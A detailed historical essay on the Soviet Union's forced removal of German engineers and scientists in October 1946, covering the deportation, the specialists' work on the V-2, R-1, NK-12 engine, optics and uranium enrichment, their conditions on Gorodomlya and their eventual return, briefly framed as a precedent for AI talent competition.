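# Operation Osoaviakhim: the Soviet removal of German specialists in 1946 and its use as a precedent for AI talent competition

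## How the Soviet Union took the German specialists, 1945 to October 1946

Operation Osoaviakhim is the usual name for the Soviet removal of more than 2,000 German engineers, scientists, technicians and skilled workers, with their families, from eastern Germany to the Soviet Union on 22 October 1946. Soviet officials called them "specialists", a word that covered fitters as well as professors. Only a minority had a university degree. Most had worked on aircraft, jet engines, rockets, radar or optics during the war, and most then worked for Soviet arms ministries for several years. The operation has recently become a comparison in debates over whether states should recruit, retain or seize scarce AI researchers.

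Many of the specialists were in bed when they learned of the move. In the early hours of that Tuesday, army trucks pulled up outside homes in Berlin and across the Soviet occupation zone, the part of eastern Germany under Soviet military government. According to *German Specialists in the USSR*, by the aviation historians Sobolev and Khazanov, a counter-intelligence officer with an interpreter and a group of soldiers read each household an order for immediate transfer. The soldiers then loaded the furniture. Some Germans agreed to go, and the soldiers took others by force. Each specialist received a food ration and between 3,000 and 10,000 roubles, depending on rank.

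Ninety-two trains carried the deportees east. Fritz Preikschat, an engineer who lived alone, remembered that the soldiers who came for him had a key to his flat and checked the lavatory for an escape hatch before they let him use it. In Dessau the authorities had shut down the telephones and public transport, so a man who slipped away a few hours early could not warn his colleagues. A designer at the Zeiss optical works died of a heart attack on hearing news of the deportation.

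### The race for German experts

The Soviet Union was one of four powers seeking German specialists. German engineers had built the first long-range ballistic missile, the V-2, also known as the A-4. It weighed twelve tonnes at launch, burned alcohol and liquid oxygen, and carried a tonne of explosive about 300 kilometres. The aerodynamicist Werner Albring, one of the deportees, recalled half a century later that neither the Russians nor the Americans had anything to match it (Albring (1999), in *Forschungs- und Entwicklungsprobleme von Raketen*). German firms also had turbojets in production, and their engineers knew a good deal about swept wings and gyroscopic guidance that the Allies wanted to learn.

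*Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010) explains that each government collected these experts both to get their help in copying German technology and to keep the best of them away from its rivals. These aims are usually called exploitation and denial. Britain, for instance, brought the leading German nuclear physicists to Farm Hall, an English country house, to keep them out of Soviet reach.

Reparations gave the Soviet Union legal cover for taking German specialists. According to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*, the Allies agreed at Yalta in February 1945 that German reparations would include forced labour. In practice, the victors also treated know-how as a form of reparations. Historians call this "intellectual reparations", and *Die Deportation der wissenschaftlichen Intelligenz an den Universitäten der SBZ nach 1945* (Schmidt, 2017) applies the term to both American and Soviet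 seizures.

The Americans got to the rocket engineers first. Their troops had reached Thuringia, where the main V-2 factory stood, before the agreed occupation zones took effect. Thousands of concentration-camp prisoners had died while building the missile at this underground factory, the Mittelwerk. By the time the Americans withdrew, they held Wernher von Braun, who had led the missile's development, and most of his senior colleagues. Soviet engineers who arrived in July 1945 found the factory largely deserted and key documents missing, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*.

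### Hiring Germans in Germany

At first the Soviets offered the specialists jobs. In July 1945 Boris Chertok, a Soviet aerospace engineer in a major's uniform, opened Institute Rabe (short for the German for "rocket construction and development") in the Thuringian town of Bleicherode with twelve German employees. His agents crossed into the American zone and offered high salaries, food and the chance to stay in Germany, which the Americans refused to give. Few accepted. The important exception was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on the V-2's control system, who received a large house and the equivalent of $1,250 a month.

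Gröttrup could not rebuild von Braun's team because hardly any of it was left. In Albring's reconstruction, the Soviets reasoned that Germany still had a large pool of trained engineers, many of them unemployed, and that people who had designed aircraft or guns could learn rocketry. The recruits included Albring, who had never worked on a rocket, as well as a ballistics expert from the arms maker Krupp, control engineers from Göttingen and much of the design office of Arado, an aircraft firm.

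By May 1946 the Soviets had merged the rocket institutes into the Zentralwerke ("central works"), with Gröttrup as its German director. Estimates of its German workforce range from about 5,000 to 7,000. Albring put the whole staff at 7,000 in October 1946. Ursula Kuhlmann-Walter gives the same total in her foreword to his memoir, *Gorodomlya Island*, but adds that almost a third were Soviet specialists in military uniform, which would leave a little under 5,000 Germans.

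The rocket researchers in the Soviet zone worked in good conditions. Mick judges that in 1946 they were better placed than their rivals in the United States, and that Gröttrup had more say over his work than von Braun did. Soviet officials told the engineers that their rockets would deliver mail or explore space. The officials also gave them written contracts. One clause, which became very important later, let German employees cancel and stay at home if the work moved to the Soviet Union.

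The Soviet government meant to learn from the German specialists and then manage without them. It wanted the lost technical documentation restored and Soviet engineers trained by working alongside the Germans. The aviation ministry ran similar design bureaus for aircraft and engines in Dessau, Halle, Stassfurt and Berlin.

### Why the arrangement ended

All of this broke Allied agreements to disarm Germany, and the breach became harder to hide. On 29 April 1946 the four commanders-in-chief on the Allied Control Council, the body that governed occupied Germany, signed Law No. 25, which dissolved military research organisations and banned applied research on rocket engines, pulsejets and gas turbines. Vasily Sokolovsky signed for the Soviet side. Ivan Serov, the senior Soviet security official in Germany, warned Stalin that the law could cause "additional difficulties". In June, according to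 Sobolev and Khazanov, the American general Lucius Clay proposed sending inspectors into every zone and told Sokolovsky that he knew of jet production in the Soviet zone.

The new law cannot be the whole explanation, because the decision came first. Stalin decided on 2 April to move people and equipment, and a decree of 17 April instructed the aviation ministry to bring over 1,400 German engineers and workers. Soviet officials were also worried about security. Anatoly Zak's *German A-4 team in Moscow*, on RussianSpaceWeb, describes a letter of 7 May in which A. G. Mrykin, of the Soviet artillery directorate, complained to Serov that too many Germans knew about Soviet plans for follow-on missiles. These Germans moved about fairly freely close to the American zone, so any of them could leave and take that knowledge with them.

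Some Soviet leaders opposed the transfer because it would bring in competitors. Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet engineer at the rocket institute in Thuringia and later the head of the Soviet space effort, hoped to build a rocket team of his own. Chertok told Smithsonian magazine that Korolev disliked German participation from the start and saw the Germans as "potential competitors". Chertok favoured the transfer because the joint work had gone well and he wanted more of it. His side won in 1946, but Korolev's view had considerable influence once the Germans were in Russia.

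### From the decree to the trains

On 13 May 1946 Stalin signed the decree that founded the Soviet missile industry (USSR Council of Ministers (1946)). Its seventeenth point settled that the design bureaus and the German specialists would move to the USSR by the end of the year. The decree sets no target number, although later accounts sometimes give one of 2,000. Another clause reserved 150 prefabricated Finnish houses and 40 log buildings of eight flats each for the Germans by 15 October, which comes to at least 470 homes. The same decree also allotted 70 million marks to rocket work in Germany, so the Zentralwerke kept hiring and building for five months after Stalin had decided to end its work there. Its German staff did not know about the decision.

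Serov ran the preparations. He was a deputy minister of the MVD, the interior ministry, and a deputy head of the Soviet military administration in Germany. Many accounts wrongly assign the operation to the NKVD, which had become the MVD in March 1946, and some to the KGB, which did not exist until 1954.

On 24 August he wrote to Georgy Malenkov, the party official who oversaw rocketry, and enclosed a draft decree. The plan was to collect everyone across the zone at once, between 15 and 20 October, so that nobody had time to flee. Sokolovsky would supply troops, trucks, railway wagons, fuel and rations, while the MVD guarded the trains. Serov told the heads of the design organisations to list their most useful people, whether or not they wished to go, and to keep it secret. He had some 2,500 officers for the night of the operation. His ministry also had experience from deporting entire peoples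 within the Soviet Union.

The date slipped to 22 October, two days after elections in the Soviet zone and Berlin. A London radio correspondent in Berlin guessed at the time that the Soviets had delayed the operation to avoid hurting the vote. This is plausible, since Serov's original window ran up to polling day, but unconfirmed. Some accounts trace the date to a decree of 9 July, which is hard to reconcile with the dates in Serov's August plan.

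### How many people, and which

The historian Matthias Uhl's *Stalins V-2* (2001) gives the most detailed count, with 2,552 specialists and 4,008 relatives, a total of 6,560 people. The table compares Uhl's figures with the list that Serov received about two weeks before the operation, as RussianSpaceWeb reproduces it.

| Receiving ministry | On Serov's list | Taken (Uhl) | Share of those taken |
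|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation industry (aircraft, jet engines, some missiles) | 1,250 | 1,385 | 54.3% |
| Armaments (liquid-fuel rockets, optics) | 500 | 515 | 20.2% |
| Telecommunications (radar, telemetry) | 350 | 358 | 14.0% |
| Light industry | – | 107 | 4.2% |
| Chemical industry | – | 81 | 3.2% |
| Shipbuilding (gyroscopes, navigation) | 25 | 62 | 2.4% |
| Agricultural machinery (solid-fuel rockets) | 30 | 27 | 1.1% |
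| Cinema and photography | – | 14 | 0.5% |
| Petroleum | – | 3 | 0.1% |
| Total | 2,155 | 2,552 | 100% |

More than half of the specialists worked in aviation. Sobolev and Khazanov's plant-by-plant figures for the aviation ministry are somewhat lower, at 1,250 specialists and 2,308 relatives, but the proportions are much the same.

The armaments row includes the optics and glass staff of Zeiss and Schott in Jena as well as rocket engineers, and some rocket engineers went to other ministries. Zak counts 177 German rocket specialists in the USSR. Of the Germans in rocket work, 136 joined NII-88, the new missile institute near Moscow, 23 went to an engine bureau then under the aviation ministry, and a further group worked on flight control under the ministry responsible for radio. A higher figure of about 302 also circulates, and the difference may depend on who is counted as a rocket worker.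 On these figures, the rocket specialists, for whom the operation is best known, were between 7 and 12 per cent of those taken.

Other totals for the operation measure slightly different things. Serov's list had roughly 2,200 names, and Schmidt also gives 2,200 as the number of people taken on 22 October. Mick puts that night's total at about 2,300. Both historians count around 3,000 people for 1945 to 1947, including the nuclear scientists who went earlier, about 250 chemical and textile workers who followed on fixed-term contracts, and, on some counts, a few dozen camp internees and some prisoners of war. Uhl's 2,552 may include some of the contract workers, since it counts 107 people in light industry.

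Schmidt accepts a ceiling of about 8,000 people for all the transfers together, including families, citing a card index of the specialists in the German federal archives. The much larger published figures are wrong. Kurt Magnus, a gyroscope specialist among the deportees, wrote in a memoir that the Soviets had carried off around 20,000 Germans in one night, including women and children. American and West German bodies once published estimates of 20,000 to 30,000, which Schmidt rejects as far too high. Sobolev and Khazanov at one point mistakenly describe 7,000 "specialists", though their own text elsewhere shows that this figure includes relatives.

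The leading nuclear scientists, among them the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz, Manfred von Ardenne and Nikolaus Riehl, went to the Soviet Union in the summer of 1945, more than a year before the October 1946 operation. Uhl's breakdown of the deportees has no nuclear row. Smithsonian magazine makes a second common error when it places most of the deportees who were not rocket specialists in the aircraft and nuclear industries.

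The origin of the operation's name is doubtful. Osoaviakhim was a Soviet civil-defence society that trained volunteers in aviation and related skills. Zak treats the word as the plan's Soviet code name, but Christoph Mick's book *Forschen für Stalin* (2000) reports no trace of that use in Soviet archives. The earliest known appearance is in a dispatch of 23 October 1946 from a news agency in the American zone, which wrote "Aktion Ossawakim". American intelligence then adopted the label, which may well have begun as a journalist's mistake.

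### Protests and the Soviet reply

The Berlin Social Democrats protested on the day itself. On 24 October the British representative on the four-power command in Berlin, with American and French support, complained that the removal of 400 people from the city, some of them residents of the British sector, violated labour law and human rights. Soviet officials replied that the Western Allies had done the same thing, and that the Germans had freely signed contracts for two or three years. On 29 October Sokolovsky told Frank Howley, the American commandant in Berlin, that he had never asked at what hour the Americans and British collected their technicians, and wondered why they cared so much about the hour he had collected his.

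The evidence contradicts the claim about contracts. On 24 October, 47 employees of the Dessau aircraft bureau wrote to the Soviet aviation minister that officials had rejected every attempt to put the promises made to them into a contract. They asked him to leave their families in Germany, but in the end more than four-fifths of the aviation specialists' close relatives went too. The deportees also learned that their existing contracts, which allowed them to stay in Germany, were void. Mick finds that the Germans saw the deportation as a breach of contract, and that it offended even those who had been willing to go to the Soviet Union later.

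Sokolovsky's retort had more substance, because the Americans had moved scientists out of Thuringia and Saxony in June 1945, which Schmidt also calls a "deportation". Some of the specialists the Western powers secured came willingly, while others came under pressure, which could include a period of detention. But the Western powers had not collected more than 2,000 specialists and their families in a single night, as the Soviet Union did.

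The Control Council never resolved the matter. Its coordinating committee adjourned the discussion on 29 October because the two sides could not agree on whether the Germans had gone voluntarily. Soviet officials were franker with the Germans themselves. On 6 December they handed Gröttrup back a protest he had dictated on the train to Moscow. Without mentioning free will, they told him that the USSR had a legal right to use Germans to rebuild the country and that they could send him to the Urals if he did not cooperate.

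## What the Germans contributed to Soviet rockets, aircraft, optics and nuclear weapons

The German rocket engineers reached the Soviet Union at the end of October 1946 with their reconstruction of the V-2 unfinished. They had spent more than a year on it in Thuringia, working from leftover parts. Stalin wanted to see German missiles fly before Soviet engineers moved on to their own designs. NII-88, the new missile institute outside Moscow, had parts for about a dozen rockets and a factory with a leaking roof, and it still had to translate the drawings into Russian.

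*Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000) describes how German guidance specialists on Gorodomlya, the lake island where about half of the NII-88 group lived, built a simulator of missile trajectories in a month. Heinz Jaffke helped set up engine test stands near Zagorsk, and Gröttrup supervised the building of a special railway car that served the launch pad.

### The V-2 flights of 1947

In the summer of 1947 the Soviet army built a launch site at Kapustin Yar, on the steppe near Stalingrad. Thirteen Germans were among the roughly 2,200 people who went there that autumn. On 18 October the first V-2 to fly from Soviet soil covered 207 kilometres and came down 30 kilometres to the left of its target. Korolev and Gröttrup hugged each other before anyone on the range knew about the error. Two days later the next rocket swung hard to the left and vanished into cloud. Someone joked over the loudspeakers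 that it had fallen near Saratov, a populous region. Serov, who had organised the deportation, was on the range and demanded to know whether this was true. The rocket had not fallen near Saratov, but it had missed its target by about 180 kilometres.

Dmitry Ustinov, the armaments minister, asked the Germans for help. Kurt Magnus, a gyroscope specialist, and Johannes Hoch, who worked on flight control, did much to find the fault in the guidance system, and the launches continued. Each of the thirteen Germans received a bonus of 15,000 roubles, more than an average Soviet engineer earned in a year. Magnus had never worked at Peenemünde, the wartime V-2 centre, so he contributed his knowledge of gyroscopes more than any past experience with the missile.

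By 13 November the range had launched eleven V-2s, six of them assembled at NII-88 and five in Germany. All eleven left the pad, but only five reached their targets.

### The R-1 and Glushko's engines

The Americans had taken about 100 V-2s home and could learn by firing them. The Soviets had roughly a fifth as many, so they built a copy, the R-1. It looked much like the V-2, apart from a redesigned tail and instrument bay, and had a range of about 270 kilometres. The hard part was manufacturing it. Korolev warned his superiors that the job involved more than copying German technology in Soviet materials, and Soviet factories did have to learn to make large sheets of special alloys, new cables and relays, and equipment for storing liquid oxygen.

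No Germans were present when the R-1 first flew in September 1948. The first missile veered 51 degrees off course and landed ten kilometres away. The first successful flight, on 10 October, covered 288 kilometres. By Siddiqi's count, nine of the twelve launches that autumn achieved the planned range, but only one missile hit the 16-by-8-kilometre target area. The army was unhappy with the accuracy. Even so, two years after the deportation, Soviet engineers could build and fire their own version of the V-2 without Germans present.

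German help with engines is harder to assess. Valentin Glushko, the chief Soviet designer of rocket engines, received 23 Germans at his bureau in Khimki, near Moscow. According to RussianSpaceWeb, one ran oxygen production and others held senior posts in the workshops and on the test stand. Glushko's RD-100 was a Soviet-built version of the V-2 engine. It produced 25 tonnes of thrust and powered the R-1. His RD-101 reached 35 tonnes by using stronger alcohol and a higher combustion pressure. It powered the R-2, a longer missile with twice the range, though some accounts wrongly assign it to the R-1. The RD-103, with 44 tonnes, powered the later R-5.

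Siddiqi writes that Glushko had no interest in the Germans' talents and they soon had to go back to NII-88. According to RussianSpaceWeb, they stayed at Khimki until 1950 but had only piecemeal assignments after mid-1948. This account fits better with the posts they held. Some of the work was humiliating. Smithsonian magazine reports that Glushko's Germans were taken off another engine, the RD-102, and had to design foundations for industrial buildings.

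The German specialists can safely be credited only with helping on the RD-100 engine and perhaps on the first improvements to it. German writers have also credited them with a part in two experimental engines, the KS-50 and the ED-140, which were steps toward a much larger one. But the Russian publication behind this claim does not credit the Germans, and the KS-50 dates from 1949, after their active involvement had ended.

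### Gröttrup's own missiles

In June 1947 Gröttrup proposed a new missile, the G-1, which would carry almost a tonne over 600 kilometres, about twice the range of the V-2. The thin walls of its propellant tanks would form the rocket's outer shell, whereas the V-2 had a separate shell around its tanks. Gas from the combustion chamber would drive the propellant pumps, removing the need for a separate peroxide generator and saving about 180 kilograms. Much of the guidance equipment would stay on the ground and steer the rocket along a radio beam. The warhead would separate in flight, so the rest of the rocket would not have to survive re-entry.

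Korolev's department was already working on the R-2, which had the same range. At a review in September 1947, his deputy, Vasily Mishin, argued against the G-1, saying that Soviet industry could build the R-2 fairly soon with what it had, while the G-1 would need a radical overhaul of factories and test facilities. Gröttrup suggested developing both, but the ministry could not afford two programmes, and the institute's council asked him for more detail. In December 1948 he returned with a design that had a range of 810 kilometres and better accuracy. The reviewers praised the work. Gröttrup told them it was pointless to continue unless his team could build and test the missile, but the council still declined to approve it.

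The Germans went on to produce several more designs, all on paper.

| German design | Soviet index | Intended range and load | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-1 | R-10 | 600 km, later 810 km, with about 1 tonne | Load-bearing tanks, radio-beam guidance |
| G-1M | R-13 | 1,100 km | G-1 body with improved V-2 engines |
| G-2 | R-12 | 2,500 km with 1 tonne | Three engines, two of them dropped in flight |
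| G-3 | – | 8,000–10,000 km with 3–5 tonnes | Outline study of an intercontinental missile |
| G-4 | R-14 | 3,000 km with 3 tonnes | Finless cone with a swivelling engine |
| G-5 | R-15 | Winged rival to the G-4 | Small ramjet aircraft on top of a G-1 |

(The R-12 and R-14 that the Soviet Union later deployed were unrelated missiles.)

The G-4 was the most original of the Germans' missile designs. Ustinov came to Gorodomlya in April 1949 to ask for it himself and gave the team three months. He did not tell them that Korolev was designing a missile, the R-3, to the same specification. The Germans considered as many as ten layouts, according to Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island*, but Gröttrup favoured a slim cone almost from the start.

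The V-2 needed tail fins to keep it pointing forwards, and it steered with vanes in the exhaust. The G-4's conical body, 25 metres long, was stable enough to fly without fins. Its single engine, with 100 tonnes of thrust, could swivel by up to four degrees to steer the rocket. Exhaust from the pumps, blown through a small movable nozzle, would stop the rocket from rolling. Von Braun's team used a similar nozzle on the American Jupiter missile in the 1950s. The G-4's design changes saved a great deal of weight. Without propellant it would have weighed seven tonnes, including a three-tonne warhead.

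Ustinov sent Korolev and two colleagues to inspect the G-4 design in October 1949, and they took the results back to Moscow. Soviet engineers kept asking questions about it during 1950, but no order to build it came.

Chertok blamed Korolev's ambition to lead the rocket programme. Zak finds this naive, because Ustinov could have ordered Korolev to work under Gröttrup, and Korolev did have to work under rivals at other times. Zak points instead to Stalin's campaign against foreign influence, which made it impossible for a German to head a secret weapons project. This convincingly explains why no German got the top job, but not why the ministry never built a German design under a Soviet chief. Mishin's point about factories was probably more important in that decision. The G-4 needed an engine about three times as powerful as the RD-101. Korolev's R-3 needed an even more powerful one, and the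 Soviet government cancelled that missile too.

### Did German designs shape the R-7?

In October 1957 the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile, put Sputnik into orbit. Many people in the West assumed that captured Germans were responsible. Chertok wrote in his memoirs that the R-7 bore no "birthmarks" of German technology. Olaf Przybilski, a historian at the Technical University of Dresden, disagreed in a 1997 analysis. According to Smithsonian magazine's summary, he saw a striking resemblance between the cones that Gröttrup's team drew and the tapering shapes of the R-7 and the N1, the failed Soviet moon rocket.

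Borrowing was possible, since Korolev saw the G-4 about two months before his department finished its R-3 plan in December 1949. An experimental offshoot of the R-3 had no tail fins, but Zak notes that no Russian source has yet corroborated the claim. A similar shape is weak evidence by itself, because engineers working on the same aerodynamic problem can arrive at it independently.

The main idea of the R-7 also has a documented Soviet origin. The missile was a cluster of four boosters around a central core, with all the engines firing at take-off. Mikhail Tikhonravov, an old colleague of Korolev's, led a group at a military institute that studied multistage rockets from September 1947 and soon came to prefer clusters. In July 1948 he presented the results to Korolev and a mostly hostile audience of artillery officers. The German G-2, which also dropped engines in flight, dates from 1948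 and 1949, so Tikhonravov was at least as early. The R-7 also burned kerosene, whereas the G-4 would have used alcohol, and it steered with small auxiliary engines.

The case for German influence is stronger for the R-2. In the summer of 1946, while both teams were still in Thuringia, Gröttrup's staff submitted about 150 suggestions for improving the V-2, and the Soviet side accepted half of them. Siddiqi thinks the early R-2 studies drew heavily on German ideas. Zak traces the R-2's separating warhead to the G-1, but Korolev's engineers had apparently settled the R-2's main features by April 1947, two months before Gröttrup proposed the G-1. If the warhead was a German idea, Soviet engineers probably learned of it in Germany.

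Siddiqi calls the Germans an "essential catalyst" and argues that Sputnik might have come much later without them, but that they played "a peripheral role" after 1947. His view fits the evidence better than Chertok's or Przybilski's, although nobody can say how many years the Germans saved.

### Aircraft: one great engine and no bombers

The aviation specialists, more than half of all the deportees, had a better chance to show what they could do. At Experimental Plant No. 1, north of Moscow, Germans led the design work while about 1,500 Soviet colleagues mostly handled production. A larger group of Germans, 662 people, went to Plant No. 2 near Kuibyshev (now Samara), on the Volga, where most of them worked on engines.

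Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian who had been a senior engineer at Junkers, led work at Kuibyshev on a turboprop, a jet engine that turns a propeller. The engine began as the Jumo 022, a wartime Junkers project. The Soviet version, the TV-2, gave about 5,000 horsepower. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau needed far more for the Tu-95, a bomber meant to reach the United States, so the first prototype flew in 1952 with TV-2s coupled in pairs, each pair giving about 12,000 horsepower. It crashed the following year. The second prototype flew in 1955 with a single engine of the same power, the NK-12, in place of each pair. Later versions of the NK-12 gave about 15,000 horsepower, and no more powerful turboprop has gone into regular service.

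The NK in NK-12 stands for Nikolai Kuznetsov, the plant's Soviet chief designer, whose own engineers completed the engine as the Germans went home. Sobolev and Khazanov still treat the TV-2 and the NK-12 as one line of development that began with a German design team. The NK-12 is arguably the most important single product of the 1946 deportation.

Brunolf Baade's bureau at Plant No. 1 had 332 Germans but achieved much less. They brought with them the EF-131, a six-engined jet bomber with forward-swept wings, based on a wartime Junkers design. They then developed it into the EF-140, replacing the six engines with two more powerful Soviet ones. Both aircraft flew, but neither went into production. Baade's last Soviet project, a swept-back-wing bomber called the "150", flew in the early 1950s, by which time Tupolev had the Tu-16. Baade later used his experience in East Germany, where he led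 the design of a jet airliner.

Tupolev needed an engine that nobody else could supply, but Baade was offering complete bombers to an air force that already had Tupolev and Ilyushin to design them. The smaller aviation groups also had mixed results. At Kuibyshev, 61 instrument engineers under a Dr Lehrtes developed an autopilot that did well on an American B-25 bomber in 1949, and they also made control equipment for a Soviet cruise missile. Another group, at Tushino near Moscow, worked on a 24-cylinder, 4,800-horsepower diesel aircraft engine just as jets and turboprops were making such engines obsolete.

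### Optics from Jena

In Jena the Soviets wanted production lines as well as laboratories. A secret order of 16 July 1946 from the armaments ministry covered both Zeiss, which made lenses and instruments, and Schott, which made the glass. Precision optics depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and documents do not fully record. A recipe for optical glass gives the ingredients, but someone still has to judge the melt and cool it slowly enough to avoid flaws. People also learn grinding and polishing at the bench. The ministry therefore took production workers along with the designers to set up the lines and train Soviet staff. Soviet teams also dismantled much of the Zeiss works and shipped the machinery east.

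Sobolev and Khazanov list optical works near Moscow and in Leningrad and Kiev among the plants that received Germans. The Kiev plant got the production line for Zeiss's Contax camera and sold the camera as the Kiev for about four decades. The works at Krasnogorsk, near Moscow, made lenses to Zeiss designs. An arms ministry presumably cared more about gunsights, rangefinders and aerial cameras. But the military gains are hard to measure, and historians have written far less about the Jena group than about the rocket engineers.

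### The bomb project

Nikolaus Riehl, Gustav Hertz and Manfred von Ardenne, the best-known Germans in the Soviet nuclear programme, had been working in it since 1945. The removals of October 1946 added little to the programme, although they seem to have included some heavy-water chemists from the Leuna works.

Riehl's contribution is the easiest to identify. During the war he had directed research at the Auer company, which produced uranium oxide for the German army. From 1945 to 1950 he ran uranium production at Plant No. 12 in Elektrostal, east of Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, used plutonium. Reactors make plutonium from uranium, so the bomb depended on a supply of very pure uranium metal. The bomb's design followed American plans that Soviet spies had obtained, not German work.

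Hertz and von Ardenne each headed an institute near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, that worked on isotope separation. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and it is hard to separate because uranium's isotopes are chemically almost identical. Lavrenty Beria, who ran the atomic project, had first asked von Ardenne to help build the bomb. Von Ardenne suggested isotope separation instead because he realised that bomb work would stop him from ever going home.

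Manfred von Ardenne's institute tried several methods of enriching uranium at once, including magnetic separation, porous barriers that let the lighter gas through slightly faster, and centrifuges. Gustav Hertz's staff worked on diffusion and on the theory of keeping a long chain of diffusion stages stable. The centrifuges, developed by Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, had the longest influence, and modern enrichment plants use machines descended from them. Western specialists still thought them very advanced nearly twenty years later. None of this work was essential to the plutonium bomb of 1949, but it helped the enriched-uranium programme that followed.

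Captured uranium may have done more than captured scientists to bring forward the first Soviet nuclear test. Soviet search teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which the Soviets estimated saved them at least a year. There is no comparable estimate for the scientists' contribution.

### Which work transferred best

The Soviets gained most when Germans showed them how to make something that already existed, such as the V-2, optical glass or uranium metal. In these cases Soviet engineers knew what result they wanted, could check whether they had achieved it, and could learn by working next to someone who had done it before. German teams also did well with components that no Soviet bureau could yet supply, especially the NK-12 turboprop engine. Their designs for complete new missiles and bombers did badly because each competed with the work of a Soviet designer who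 had better access to the minister, the factories and the test range.

Isotope separation does not fit this pattern, since much of it was original research. Money and urgency probably explain the difference. Beria's project paid for several methods in parallel, while the armaments ministry had refused to do the same for the G-1 and the R-2. Von Ardenne and Hertz also ran their own institutes, with laboratories where they could test their ideas, while Gröttrup never got to build any of his missiles.

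## How the specialists were treated, and how Operation Paperclip differed

The Soviet ministries paid the Germans well, including those whose designs they never built. A salary notice from December 1946 set Gröttrup's pay at 7,000 roubles a month. Boris Chertok, who supervised the German guidance engineers at NII-88, earned 3,000. Pay depended on academic rank, and one account puts Gröttrup's salary at only 4,500 because he had a diploma but no doctorate. Germans with doctorates, such as Magnus, received 6,000, as much as Korolev. The Gröttrups had a six-room villa outside Moscow and a BMW with a driver, while Chertok's family lived in two rooms of a shared flat.

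Conditions for Soviet staff at NII-88 were so poor that at least 1,832 people quit in 1946. The Germans could not change jobs, go home or even spend a holiday in Germany. The armaments ministry had planned from the start to keep them apart from its own designers. RussianSpaceWeb dates the secret order that created the NII-88 branch on Gorodomlya island to 31 August 1946, seven weeks before the deportation. The branch was meant to employ German rocket engineers while isolating them from the institute's main work. By early 1948 the ministry had moved the rest of the NII-88 Germans to the island.

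Families on Gorodomlya lived behind barbed wire. They could leave for short periods with a permit and a Soviet escort, according to Smithsonian magazine, and the housewives who crossed the lake each week to shop pushed up prices at the local market. The island had a school with as many as 150 German pupils, and in 1948 the Germans built a tennis court. Magnus called the island a "Gulag-de-luxe" and remembered fear and uncertainty more than hardship.

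The Germans also learned very little about Soviet projects. Soviet engineers used the work of Johannes Hoch, the flight-control expert, to build a device that simulated the steering of the R-2, but nobody told Hoch about the R-2's test flights.

### How their effort declined

Mick used the specialists' memoirs and reports by factory directors, ministries and trade-union officials to trace how the specialists' effort changed over time. He finds that the leading rocket engineers were still highly motivated just after the deportation, although they deeply resented it. For the first two or three years, many specialists believed that the sooner they fulfilled the plan, the sooner they would go home. They finished their projects and received bonuses, but the ministries then gave them new projects.

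As early as 1947 and 1948, some engineers on Gorodomlya did only what their jobs required and kept their ideas to themselves. The authorities took this for a deliberate attempt to wreck the plan and tightened supervision, which largely restored discipline, though some passive resistance continued in 1949.

Elsewhere the protests were more open. At NII-380, another research institute, the Germans' contracts ran out in May 1949. The director ignored their demand to go home and refused to negotiate new terms, so thirteen specialists stayed away from work for a week. They came back when the ministry intervened and extended the contracts by a year. Nobody punished them, and the dispute broke out again when the year was up. In 1950, however, two other men received 25-year prison sentences as "ringleaders" of a half-day strike. But the police arrested only a few dozen Germans in all, and usually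 tolerated behaviour that would have sent a Soviet citizen to a labour camp.

By the end of 1949 the managers' main complaint was a lack of ideas from the specialists. In December the director of Plant No. 2 near Kuibyshev noted that the key experts had stopped doing creative work and making suggestions. In February 1950 Ustinov wrote to Nikolai Bulganin, a senior member of the government, about similar problems among the Germans in his ministry. Nikolaus Riehl, the uranium expert, refused new scientific tasks towards the end of his stay and influenced colleagues to do the same.

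These Soviet reports may be exaggerated. Brandner's team was developing its turboprop at Plant No. 2, so at least some of the Germans there were still working hard. The ministries had begun to find the Germans too expensive, and a director who wanted to get rid of them had a reason to call them useless. But the Germans' own memoirs describe the same loss of interest, so the decline was real, though its extent is uncertain.

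### Why the ministries could not order ideas

In Mick's explanation, a manager can see whether an engineer comes to work, completes a calculation and meets a deadline. But the manager cannot tell whether an engineer who proposes nothing new has no ideas or is keeping them to himself. Threats can therefore enforce attendance and routine work, but they are a poor way to obtain inventions.

The Germans also had a good reason to withhold proposals, because a productive expert was worth keeping and a good proposal could lengthen his stay. An unproductive one drew a high salary and needed guarding, but gave the ministry little in return. Many specialists deliberately tried to become such a burden by turning down new responsibilities and sending letters of protest. Soviet leaders understood that rewards encouraged creativity better than fear did, and they offered money and privileges. But most of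 the Germans wanted above all to go home, and they had seen that finishing a project did not get them there.

Isolation made even the willing specialists less valuable. They had little contact with Soviet research, so their knowledge gradually became outdated, a process Mick calls "dequalification". The ministries kept paying the same high salaries, plus the cost of keeping the Germans apart, for expertise that was worth less each year.

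Ferdinand Brandner also wanted to go home, but he drew the opposite conclusion. An ardent Nazi during the war, he believed that "only our work, our technical achievement" would get his group released, and he imposed a strict regime on his department that made many of his colleagues hate him. In the 1950s, some who had moved to West Germany helped block his appointment to a senior post at the engine maker Humboldt-Deutz. But his department produced the TV-2. Forced specialists could evidently do excellent work if they thought it would earn their release. Brandner also had an advantage over Gröttrup, because Tupolev needed his engine.

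Mick finds that the rocket engineers who agreed to work on anti-aircraft missiles returned to Germany several years after the last of those who had not. Late in 1950 Gröttrup resigned as head of the German group, hoping that nobody would take his place. Hoch did, but four days later the Soviets moved him and five supporters to Moscow to work on anti-aircraft missiles, which Gröttrup and most of the others had refused to do.

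### The delayed return

The Soviet authorities kept leading experts whom the ministries no longer wanted for one to five years after their original projects had ended, so that their knowledge of recent Soviet work would go out of date. On Gorodomlya, the armaments ministry cut off the engineers' access to secret documents in March 1950 and ended their work on long-range missiles the next month. The engineers then had minor jobs, such as designing boat engines, and spent much of their time on sport and gardening. Heavy drinking was common, and there were suicide attempts. The security ministry also punished the most outspoken critics by delaying their return by up to two more years.

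Glushko's Germans left in September 1950. The Gorodomlya group went home in three waves, in December 1951, June 1952 and November 1953, and Gröttrup was in the last. According to a Cambridge thesis, *Britain's exploitation of Occupied Germany for scientific and technical intelligence*, some 3,000 deported scientists from all fields returned between 1949 and 1958.

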